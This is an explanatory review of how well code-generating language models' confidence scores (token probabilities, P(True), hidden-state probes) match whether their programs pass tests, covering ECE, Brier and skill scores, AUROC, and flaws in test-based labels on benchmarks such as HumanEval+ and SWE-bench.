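# How well code-generating models' confidence matches whether their programs work

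## What does it mean for a code model's confidence to be calibrated?

A code-generating model is a language model that writes a program from a written request or a half-finished file. These programs often fail. The model can also indicate how likely each program is to work, and this confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the programs work when run. If a model gives each program in a large batch a confidence of 70%, about 70% of them should work. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days should see rain on about 70% of them.

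Researchers usually say a program works if it is functionally correct, meaning that it does what its specification asks. They judge this by running unit tests, short checks that call the program with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) established this approach in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They built Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem supplies a function's name, its arguments and a docstring (a comment describing what the function should do). The model writes the body, and the function counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests (7.7 on average). Chen and colleagues preferred tests to comparison with a reference solution because many different programs can do the same job. However, a test suite with too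 few tests can pass wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval and found that measured pass rates dropped.

The standard summary is pass@1, the chance that a single program from the model passes. If the model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is c/n, and pass@1 is the average over all problems. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a multi-agent coding system, still uses this estimator. Pass@1 is also the base rate for a set of problems, meaning the share of the model's programs that pass.

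A base rate depends on both the model and the set of tasks. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, measured base rates for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 of 72% on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, 65% on HumanEval, and 33% on filling in single lines of real Python projects. Pass rates vary even more between problems within a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems on which Codex passed with probability 0.9 (add one to every item in a list), 0.17 (sum the odd numbers in even positions) and 0.005 (undo a simple text scrambling). The base rate over those three problems is about 0.36, which is not close to the probability for any of them, so a useful confidence signal has to be more informative than that average.

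### Where a confidence number comes from

Researchers estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens it writes, from its answers to questions about the code, or from its internal activity.

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it did write gives the probability of the whole text. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2021) scored answers to quiz and reading questions this way in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*. Spiess and colleagues tried both the product and the average of the token probabilities on code. For a program of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.98, the average is 0.98 but the product is about 0.13. Both figures measure how expected the text was, given the prompt, rather than the probability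 that the program passes its tests. A good program may be unexpected because there were many other good ways to write it.

Asking a model about its code produces two measures of confidence. Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when a prompt requests one. P(True) comes from the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The prompt repeats the question, shows the model's own proposed answer and offers two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model puts on the first option. Spiess and colleagues add a normalised version for code, because a model may spread its probability over "True", "true" and other openings. They divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so if "True" gets 0.30 and "False" gets 0.20, the raw figure is 0.30 and the normalised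 one is 0.60.

Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token, layer by layer, to predict the next one. Turning them into a confidence score requires programs with known test results. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes two methods, both of which use the hidden state at the last token of a prompt that asks the model whether a piece of code is correct. The first fits a probe, here a logistic regression that turns the hidden state into a probability that the program is correct. The second takes problems that have both a passing and a failing program, subtracts one program's hidden state from the other's, and finds the main direction that these differences share. A new program's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before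 Generation* (2026) instead uses the hidden state at the end of the task prompt, before the model has written any code.

These numbers are on different scales. The product of token probabilities approaches zero as programs get longer, while a position along a direction can be any number, including a negative one. Calibration measures how closely a score's values match success rates, and discrimination measures how well the score ranks passing programs above failing ones. A score can do well on one and badly on the other, and much confusion in this field comes from reporting a gain in one as a gain in both.

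### The definition, and a picture of it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the condition that nearly everyone uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Guo and colleagues wrote this definition of calibration for image and text classifiers. Jiang and colleagues applied it to generated answers, and Spiess and colleagues borrowed it from them for code. In most of their experiments, Spiess and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all its tests.

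Calibration applies to groups of programs. A single program either passes or fails, so one result can't show that a confidence of 0.7 was wrong. Evidence of miscalibration appears only when many programs with the same confidence pass more or less often than that confidence implies.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 36 of those pass. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.5, and 20 of those pass. In total, 56 programs pass, so the base rate is 0.56. The model's confidence is exactly right at 0.5, but the model is much too confident at 0.9, where only 60% of the programs pass. It is therefore not calibrated, because calibration requires confidence to match the pass rate at every level.

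A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed pass rate on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration lies along the diagonal, and overconfidence falls below it. The 100 programs in the invented example give one point on the diagonal, at (0.5, 0.5), and one well below it, at (0.9, 0.6). In practice, two programs hardly ever have exactly the same confidence, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of calibration in code models, notes that no finite sample allows exact conditioning on one value. Researchers therefore sort programs into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and plot the pass rate of each bin. Among thousands of single-line completions that Spiess and colleagues tested, those with an average token probability above 0.9 passed only 52% of the time, compared with 60% at 0.9 in the invented example.

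Guo and colleagues warn that such a diagram does not show how many samples each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few programs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) advises placing each point at the bin's mean confidence instead of its midpoint, and its sample plot includes error bars, which help readers judge whether a gap could be due to chance. In the running example, the 60% pass rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the gap to 90% is too large to be explained by chance. But the two groups' pass rates, 60% and 50%, differ by 10 points with a standard error of about 10. A hundred programs are therefore enough to show that this model is overconfident, but not that its high-confidence programs pass more often than the rest.

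### Expected calibration error

People like a single number, and the usual one is expected calibration error (ECE). It takes the gap between pass rate and mean confidence in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = sum over bins of (programs in bin / all programs) × |pass rate − mean confidence|

For the 100 programs, the ECE is 0.6 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.18. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports a far higher ECE, between 0.55 and 0.59, for models' stated confidence that their code is functionally correct. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an ECE alone does not show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident.

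A worse problem is that a score can have a perfect ECE of zero and contain no information about any single program. Suppose we replace the model's confidence with 0.56 for all 100 programs. They all fall in one bin, where the mean confidence and the pass rate are both 0.56, so the ECE is zero. Spiess and colleagues call such an ECE misleading, and Lane lists this problem first among seven disadvantages of the measure.

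Other calibration measures share this problem with ECE. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove that for the calibration measures known before their own, replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. In the example of the 100 programs, the average confidence is 0.74, and assigning 0.74 to every program leaves the ECE at 0.18, even though the confidence scores no longer distinguish between programs. Hartline and colleagues also show that a forecaster who reports the true chances of success can get a larger error than one who doesn't. Suppose the true chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and a forecaster reports each one exactly. No two reports are the same, so ECE without bins compares each report with a single pass or fail, and the error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who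 says 0.5 every time gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Binning reduces the penalty for honest reports but does not remove it. Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that removes this penalty by splitting predictions into two bins at a random point.

A tiny change in confidence can also make ECE jump, as *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows with a small example. In a version adapted to code, half the programs always pass, half always fail, and the model gives every program a confidence of 0.5, so the ECE is zero. If the confidence rises slightly for the passing programs and falls slightly for the failing ones, the ECE jumps to almost 0.5, even though the confidence now ranks every passing program above every failing one. Ordinary bins do not prevent this if a bin edge lies at 0.5, as it does with ten bins of equal width.

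ECE depends on the binning method and the size of the test set, so values from different papers may not be comparable. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Lane notes that for a model of fixed quality, measured ECE falls as the test set grows. With one program for each of HumanEval's 164 problems, ten bins average about 16 programs each. If confidence were spread evenly over those bins, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of roughly 0.08 by chance, so a difference of a few hundredths in ECE on HumanEval means very little.

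### Brier score and skill score

The Brier score avoids bins. Code a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, take the difference between confidence and outcome for each program, square it, and average:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, 36 programs contribute 0.1² each, 24 contribute 0.9² each and 40 contribute 0.5² each, for an average of 0.298. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the 24 programs that failed at a confidence of 0.9, because squaring gives confident mistakes more weight.

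A forecaster cannot improve an expected Brier score by misreporting, so the honest forecaster above comes to no harm. But the score mixes several things. Lane sets out the standard split into three terms, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and pass rate, averaged over programs (despite the name, lower is better). Resolution is how far the groups' pass rates lie from the base rate. Uncertainty depends on the base rate alone. For the 100 programs:

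0.054 − 0.0024 + 0.2464 = 0.298

The largest part of the score, 0.2464, does not depend on the quality of the model's confidence. Miscalibration adds 0.054, and lowering the 0.9 group's confidence to 0.6 would remove all of it. Separating better programs from worse ones improves the score by only 0.0024.

Since uncertainty dominates, raw Brier scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Kadavath and colleagues ran into this on HumanEval: their small models' programs were almost always wrong, so a small model could get an excellent Brier score by doubting everything. The remedy is to compare with a forecaster who has no skill and gives the base rate every time. That forecaster's Brier score, the reference, is base rate × (1 − base rate). It is highest, at 0.25, when half the programs pass. The skill score is then the proportional improvement:

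Skill score = (reference − Brier score) / reference

With a base rate of 0.56, the reference score is 0.246 and the skill score of the 100 programs is about −0.21, so the model's confidence predicts correctness less well than always predicting 0.56 would. Even useful forecasts can have small positive skill scores. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for good forecast quality, and that the news site FiveThirtyEight reports about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions.

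The skill score is the best single figure of those described here, but it combines calibration with discrimination. A reader who sees −0.21 cannot tell whether the model ranks its programs badly or ranks them well but reports confidence on the wrong scale. The comparison also slightly favors the unskilled forecaster, which uses the base rate of the programs under test, a number that a developer starting a new project does not have.

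### AUROC, and what discrimination leaves out

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen passing program has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 56 × 44 = 2,464 pairs of one passing and one failing program. The passing program scores higher in 720 pairs, the failing one scores higher in 480, and 1,264 are ties, so the AUROC is (720 + 1,264 / 2) / 2,464, or about 0.55.

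AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is, in the words of Kadavath and colleagues, "indifferent to calibration". If each of the 56 passing programs had a score of 0.2 and each of the 44 failing ones 0.1, the AUROC would be a perfect 1. As probabilities, though, these scores would be badly calibrated, because the programs given a 20% chance of success all passed.

| Confidence given to the same 100 programs | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
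|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 programs, 0.5 for 40 | 0.18 | 0.298 | −0.21 | 0.55 |
| 0.56 for every program | 0 | 0.246 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 for each pass, 0.1 for each fail | 0.49 | 0.363 | −0.47 | 1.00 |

The scores in the last row rank the programs perfectly but do worst in every other column. They are also the easiest to fix, because simple rescaling would turn 0.2 into 1 and 0.1 into 0. Rescaling can't fix the middle row, because its scores lack the information needed to tell working programs from failing ones.

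When a test set mixes easy and hard tasks, a confidence score can get a high AUROC just by separating the easy tasks from the hard ones. Of the HumanEval problems discussed earlier, Codex solves one with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.005. If it writes 200 programs for each, about 180 pass on the easy problem and one on the hard problem. A score based only on which problem a program is for, ignoring the code, gets an AUROC of about 0.95. That score could help someone decide which tasks to give a model, but not pick the best of ten attempts at the same task.

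### What a developer could do with it

Spiess and colleagues describe a policy that a software team might adopt: accept high-confidence code after a quick look, review medium-confidence code carefully, and discard low-confidence code or rewrite the prompt. Discrimination alone is enough for part of this policy. A reviewer with time for only 40 of the 100 programs needs only to rank them by confidence, and she should review the 40 with a confidence of 0.5. She will find 20 failures, against an average of 17.6 in a random 40. This gain is small, but it doesn't depend on the confidence values being accurate.

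Deciding where to stop reviewing is different, because it requires weighing the chance of failure against the cost of checking. Suppose a review costs one unit and always catches a fault, while a missed fault costs eight. With calibrated confidence p, skipping the review costs 8 × (1 − p) on average, so skipping is cheaper whenever p is above 0.875. A developer who trusts the model's confidence will therefore skip reviewing the 60 programs marked 0.9, expecting six failures at a cost of 48, compared with 60 for reviewing them all. In fact, 24 fail, at a cost of 192. Reviewing the other 40 programs brings her total to 232.

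If she had used the base rate of 0.56 for every program, she would have reviewed all 100, and her total loss would have been 100. The base rate leads to a better decision than the overconfident number, as the negative skill score implies. But because 0.56 is below 0.875, it never justifies skipping a review. To get her loss below 100, she needs a score that correctly gives some programs a chance of passing above 0.875.

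## Can passing tests stand in for correctness?

Every calibration figure compares a model's confidence with labels that record whether each program was right. If many labels are wrong, the figure will be wrong too. Studies of generated code can label a program by whether it exactly matches a reference solution, passes tests, or is accepted by a developer. These methods often give the same program different labels.

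### Matching the original line

Exact match is the easiest label to obtain. A researcher removes a line from a finished project, asks a model to fill the gap and checks whether the new line is identical to the original. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) checked this label against test results in *Quality and Trust in LLM-generated Code*, the first version of the study discussed above. They used DyPyBench, a collection of 50 open-source Python projects with their test suites. GPT-3.5 filled in one line in each of 1,988 functions.

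| | Passed all tests | Failed at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the original line | 17.06% | 6.89% | 23.96% |
| Did not match | 16.16% | 59.89% | 76.04% |

About half of the completions that passed the tests did not match the original line, so exact match marks a lot of working code as wrong. More surprisingly, 6.89% of all completions, or 29% of the matches, matched the original and still failed. (The paper's text gives 6.89% as a share of the matches, but its table shows a share of all completions.) Spiess and colleagues attribute these failures to flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Here the results depended on things like network conditions and test order.

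A matching line is the project's own code, so these failures give a rough error rate for the tests. If flaky tests affect all correct lines equally, only about 71% of lines from a model that was always right would pass. The base rate of 33% would also be too low, and the true share of correct completions would be about 47% if no wrong line passed. Test errors may therefore explain some of the overconfidence described earlier in high-probability completions.

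The choice of label also changes how good a confidence score looks. Spiess and colleagues took the product of the token probabilities and rescaled it with a fitted curve to predict each label separately. The skill score for GPT-3.5 was 0.38 for exact match and 0.07 for passing the tests, and for Codex it was 0.43 and 0.09. The gap makes sense because these models learn to predict text that people have already written, so a line's probability is a natural guide to whether it repeats such text. Even the length of a completion had some skill for exact match (0.09 for Codex) but almost none for the tests (0.01), presumably because short lines are easier to reproduce character for character.

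Developers seldom care whether a line matches what somebody once wrote, and in bug fixing, the familiar code may itself contain the bug. On ManySStuBs4J, a set of single-line bug fixes with no tests, the best skill score for exact match was only about 0.05. Spiess and colleagues suggest the score is low because Codex tends to repeat the original mistakes.

### Wrong programs that pass

Tests check only the inputs they include. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* gives an example from HumanEval in which the task is to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not keep their order. The program still passed all of HumanEval's tests for that problem.

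The paper's system, EvalPlus, automatically adds test inputs to find such errors. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and writes some difficult inputs. EvalPlus then makes thousands of small changes to them, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discards any input that breaks the function's stated requirements. A program passes if its output matches the reference solution's on all remaining inputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, up from 9.6 by the paper's count.

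Across 26 models, pass rates were as much as 19.3% to 28.9% lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, depending on how many attempts each problem allowed. The ranking changed too, with two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beating ChatGPT on HumanEval+ but not on HumanEval. The paper also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, and each mistake can cause every program that disagrees with it to be mislabeled.

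Those results date from 2023, and the stronger test suites have since become a standard source of correctness labels. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a set of 378 MBPP tasks with extra tests from EvalPlus. The four open models they tested, of 7 to 8 billion parameters each, passed between 34% and 78% of the problems on HumanEval+ and between 46% and 71% on MBPP+. Rathnasuriya and Yang call the test outcome an "operational correctness signal" because nobody has an oracle that determines whether a program will work on every input.

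Adding tests can make a passing program fail, but not the reverse, so the same model can look more overconfident on a longer suite. Suppose a model gives every program a confidence of 0.8. If 80% of the programs pass the original tests, the model looks calibrated. If only 70% pass the longer suite, it looks overconfident by 0.1, although neither the model nor its programs have changed.

### Correct programs that fail

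In larger projects, the more serious problem may be correct programs failing the tests. The benchmark SWE-bench uses real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model sees the issue and the project's code, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that failed before the original fix, without breaking tests that already passed. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified.

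The review missed a lot. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One problem asked pylint, a code-checking tool, to use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the request, so many valid solutions failed.
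- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one fault in a function, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the unaudited problems may include more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, now marks it as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

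Some models pass the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework involved. A pass on such a problem, much like an exact match, shows that the model remembers the original fix. A confidence score that tracks memory could look good on these problems and do worse on new code.

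In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks that researchers have also used to test whether agents can predict their own success. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers reviewed the same tasks and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and any faulty tasks that the filter missed would raise that figure.

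Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were so strict that they could reject correct fixes, while others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged weak coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that pass rate must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

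METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) includes a small check of whether tests reject correct patches. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review 31 failing patches for 27 SWE-bench Verified issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue. This does not contradict OpenAI's audit, because a model can write a wrong patch for a problem with faulty tests. The sample is also small, so the true share of such issues could be almost 20%.

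Flaky tests are easier to deal with than strict ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found 34 problems with flaky tests in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. In 30 of them, even the reference solution sometimes failed. The researchers ran the tests for these problems 11 times and took the majority result. If a correct program fails 20% of runs by chance, it fails the majority vote only about 1% of the time. But rerunning doesn't help when a test requires the wrong function name, because a correct program fails it every time.

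### Whether a developer would accept the code

A maintainer can notice a bug that the tests missed, or accept a good solution with an unexpected function name. METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in the reviews.

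METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted at the time, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, which shrank the average gap between test results and acceptance from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. With 47 patches, the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's intervals leave out. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

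Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which are correctness failures that the tests missed. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's style. A model could be perfectly calibrated about whether its code works and still look overconfident if its confidence is compared with a label that also counts style.

Outside an experiment, whether reviewers accept code also depends on who wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about changes that had passed all automated checks. For refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), 146 reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, and 21 were more willing. The paper treats such differences as upper bounds, partly because the question about AI always came second. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026)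 found that maintainers gave no comment or review when closing most of the pull requests they had marked as low-quality AI work. Some gave no reason except that the code looked AI-generated.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 analysis by Tsay and colleagues of 659,501 pull requests by human authors, in which an author's history and connections with a project raised acceptance more than including tests did. A team that wants to predict its own reviewers' decisions can reasonably use acceptance as a label, but a good test suite is a better label for functional correctness.

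### What label errors do to the figures

Suppose a share a of correct programs fails the tests, and a share b of wrong programs passes them. Take a group of programs that each have a probability p of being correct. Correct programs that pass make up p(1 − a) of the group, and wrong programs that pass make up (1 − p)b. Together,

observed pass rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p

On a reliability diagram, a perfectly calibrated model's curve would then be a straight line from b to 1 − a, instead of the diagonal from 0 to 1.

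| True chance of being correct | Observed pass rate, a = 0.05 and b = 0.2 | Observed pass rate, a = 0.3 and b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.07 |

The middle column describes a weak test suite. The model looks slightly overconfident at 0.9 and clearly underconfident at 0.1. The switch from underconfidence to overconfidence comes at a confidence of b/(a + b), or 0.8. If a third of the programs have each confidence level, the ECE is 0.09, even though the model's confidence exactly matches how often its programs are correct. The last column uses a rate close to the flaky-test rate in DyPyBench. The model looks overconfident at every level in that column, with an ECE of 0.15.

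Test errors also lower measured discrimination, which is how well the confidence score separates correct programs from incorrect ones. If half the programs are correct, and the tests fail 5% of the correct ones (a = 0.05) and pass 20% of the incorrect ones (b = 0.2), then about 83% of passing programs and 6% of failing programs are correct. When the errors are unrelated to the confidence score, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by the difference between these shares, 0.77, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.73. Random errors of this kind make a useful score look weaker, but a score with a true AUROC of 0.5 would still appear as 0.5.

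A researcher who knows a and b can correct the pass rates using p = (observed pass rate − b)/(1 − a − b). This works only if both error rates are the same at every confidence level, which is doubtful. On SWE-bench Pro, the errors are concentrated in particular tasks, where nearly every correct solution may fail. A model that was less confident on vague descriptions would get a better AUROC because it spotted broken tasks, even if it could not judge its own code. Wrong programs that pass are also likely to be nearly right, like ChatGPT's list function, and a model may well be more confident in those than in programs that crash. To check whether the error rates vary with confidence, researchers would have to inspect samples of passing and failing programs by hand at each confidence level.

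## Do token probabilities show whether a program will pass?

Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any sign of confidence, because a model already computes them as it writes. They can also be well calibrated as predictions of the next token, which training rewards. Spiess and colleagues tested Codex on existing code and found that the tokens it predicted with a given probability were correct about that often.

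A model can predict the next token well without its probabilities showing whether the program works. Suppose half of all programmers would solve a task with a loop, the other half would use a built-in function, and both solutions work. A model that predicts programmers perfectly gives each solution a probability of 0.5, but whichever one it writes will pass. If 90% of programmers would make the same mistake on another task, the model gives the faulty program a probability of 0.9, even though it fails. The chance that a program sampled from the model passes is the total probability of all the programs that work, which can't be determined from the probability of one program.

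Spiess and colleagues give a real case in which GPT-3.5 had to complete a Python method, `clear`, with an optional argument, `tag`. The model wrote a line that keeps every job whose tag differs from the given one, and the line's tokens had a mean probability of 0.91. The line looks natural but has a bug. For instance, if the caller gives no tag, it removes only untagged jobs, though the caller presumably wanted to remove every job.

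### The mean, the product and the length of the program

The mean and the product of a program's token probabilities respond very differently to its length.

| Program | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 300 tokens, each with probability 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 99 tokens with probability 1 and one with 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The product of the token probabilities falls from 0.37 to 0.05 when the program triples in length. Longer programs have more places for a bug, but much of the uncertainty about individual tokens concerns variable names, the order of statements and other choices that don't change the result, and this uncertainty lowers the product too.

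The mean has the opposite weakness. It is 0.99 for all three programs, even though the model gave one token in the last program only a 10% chance. The low probability doesn't matter if that token is a variable name, but the program may well be wrong if the token decides between `<` and `<=`.

The probability of a whole program can also be too small for a computer to store. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, worked with programs of about 200 tokens. One of their examples has a log-probability of −918, or a probability below 10^−398, which a computer's standard number format rounds to zero. They therefore divided the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities once converted back from a logarithm. This avoids the rounding, but the geometric mean hides a single low-probability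 token almost as much as the ordinary mean does. For the last program in the table, the geometric mean is 0.98.

In the same example, the totals were a poor guide to correctness. The task was to count the passengers older than 60 in a list. Three correct programs from GPT-3.5 had log-probabilities between −582 and −624. Three wrong programs from CodeGen, an older open model, had −443, −850 and −918. The most probable of the six programs was wrong, although totals from different models aren't strictly comparable.

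### How well the raw scores are calibrated

Spiess and colleagues tested the mean and the product of the token probabilities on GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, an open model with 16 billion parameters. All three models are now old, so the results are mainly a baseline. The models wrote functions for HumanEval and for 880 MBPP problems, and filled in missing lines in DyPyBench. They also tried to repair 120 one-line bugs from Defects4J, which includes tests, and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J, which doesn't. Each model gave one answer per task and always chose the most probable next token.

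Without any rescaling, ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. The 0.09 comes from Codex on ManySStuBs4J, where the label was exact match. With tests as the label, the lowest value was 0.14. GPT-3.5 had these results on the four tasks with tests:

| Task | Pass rate | ECE of mean | ECE of product | Skill of mean | Skill of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in lines (DyPyBench) | 33% | 0.46 | 0.15 | −0.87 | −0.03 |
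| Functions (HumanEval) | 65% | 0.23 | 0.63 | −0.18 | −1.70 |
| Functions (MBPP) | 72% | 0.14 | 0.71 | −0.09 | −2.50 |
| Repair (Defects4J) | 19% | 0.73 | 0.28 | −3.39 | −0.63 |

On HumanEval and MBPP, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the product of token probabilities is almost the same as the pass rate. This happens when the product is close to zero for nearly every program, so the ECE mostly reflects that functions contain many tokens. The ECE also matches the pass rate for Codex and CodeGen2. The product is better calibrated on single lines, which are short and often fail.

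The mean token probability barely changes with the difficulty of the task. If GPT-3.5 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is the pass rate plus the ECE. That sum is between 0.79 and 0.92 on all four tasks, while the pass rates range from 19% to 72%. The mean looks best calibrated on MBPP because GPT-3.5 solves most of those problems. CodeGen2 passes only 29% of the same problems, and its mean has an ECE of 0.61.

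Neither score had a positive skill score for any model on any task, so always predicting the base rate was at least as good. But the scores do contain some information, since 52% of lines with a mean above 0.9 passed, compared with 33% of all lines. Rescaling made some of the skill scores positive.

Somewhat newer models look no better. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* includes token probabilities for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash on 100 security-sensitive Python tasks, with 20 programs per task at each of six settings of temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. ECE was about 0.80 for both models at every setting. At temperature zero, 16.5% of Gemini's programs passed the tests for both function and security, and all of the other 83.5% had a confidence of at least 0.8. A working program with a security hole counts as a failure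 here, so the gap between confidence and pass rate would be smaller for function alone.

### Do passing programs score higher?

A badly scaled score can still be useful if it ranks programs well. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested this on four open code models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. They used HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 libraries. For the main results, each model wrote one program per task. They computed 17 scores, some from the token probabilities, some from comparing up to ten programs for the same task, and two from a language model acting as a judge.

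Leaving out BigCodeBench, where some models passed too few tasks, the best of the 17 scores for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. Which score was best varied by model and benchmark. A basic token-probability score ranged from 0.517, for OpenCoder on MBPP+, to 0.670, for CodeLlama on HumanEval+. Even the modest AUROCs for the best scores are probably a little too high, because an AUROC based on 164 or 378 programs has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, and the highest of 17 noisy values is likely to be partly due to luck.

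The basic token-probability score and perplexity, which corrects for length, have identical AUROCs in all eight settings, so they evidently ranked the programs the same way. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether correcting for length helps.

Because each model wrote one program per task, a passing program and a failing one always come from different tasks. The scores may therefore reflect how hard the task is rather than whether the code is faulty (see the first section). Rathnasuriya and Yang also computed the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token, before it had written any of the program. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability is spread over more tokens. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, this entropy had an AUROC of 0.70, higher than any of the 17 scores computed from the finished program, which is some evidence that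 the scores reflect task difficulty. In most other settings, the scores computed before the first token had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62.

Mean token probability differs only slightly between passing and failing programs, but it also varies little from program to program, so a small gap can still be informative. On HumanEval+, CodeLlama's mean token probability was 0.962 for passing programs and 0.956 for failing ones. That gap of 0.006 is nearly half the standard deviation of about 0.013, which fits an AUROC well above 0.5. OpenCoder's token probabilities are less informative on MBPP+, where the gap is 0.002, the standard deviation is about 0.025, and the AUROC is barely above chance.

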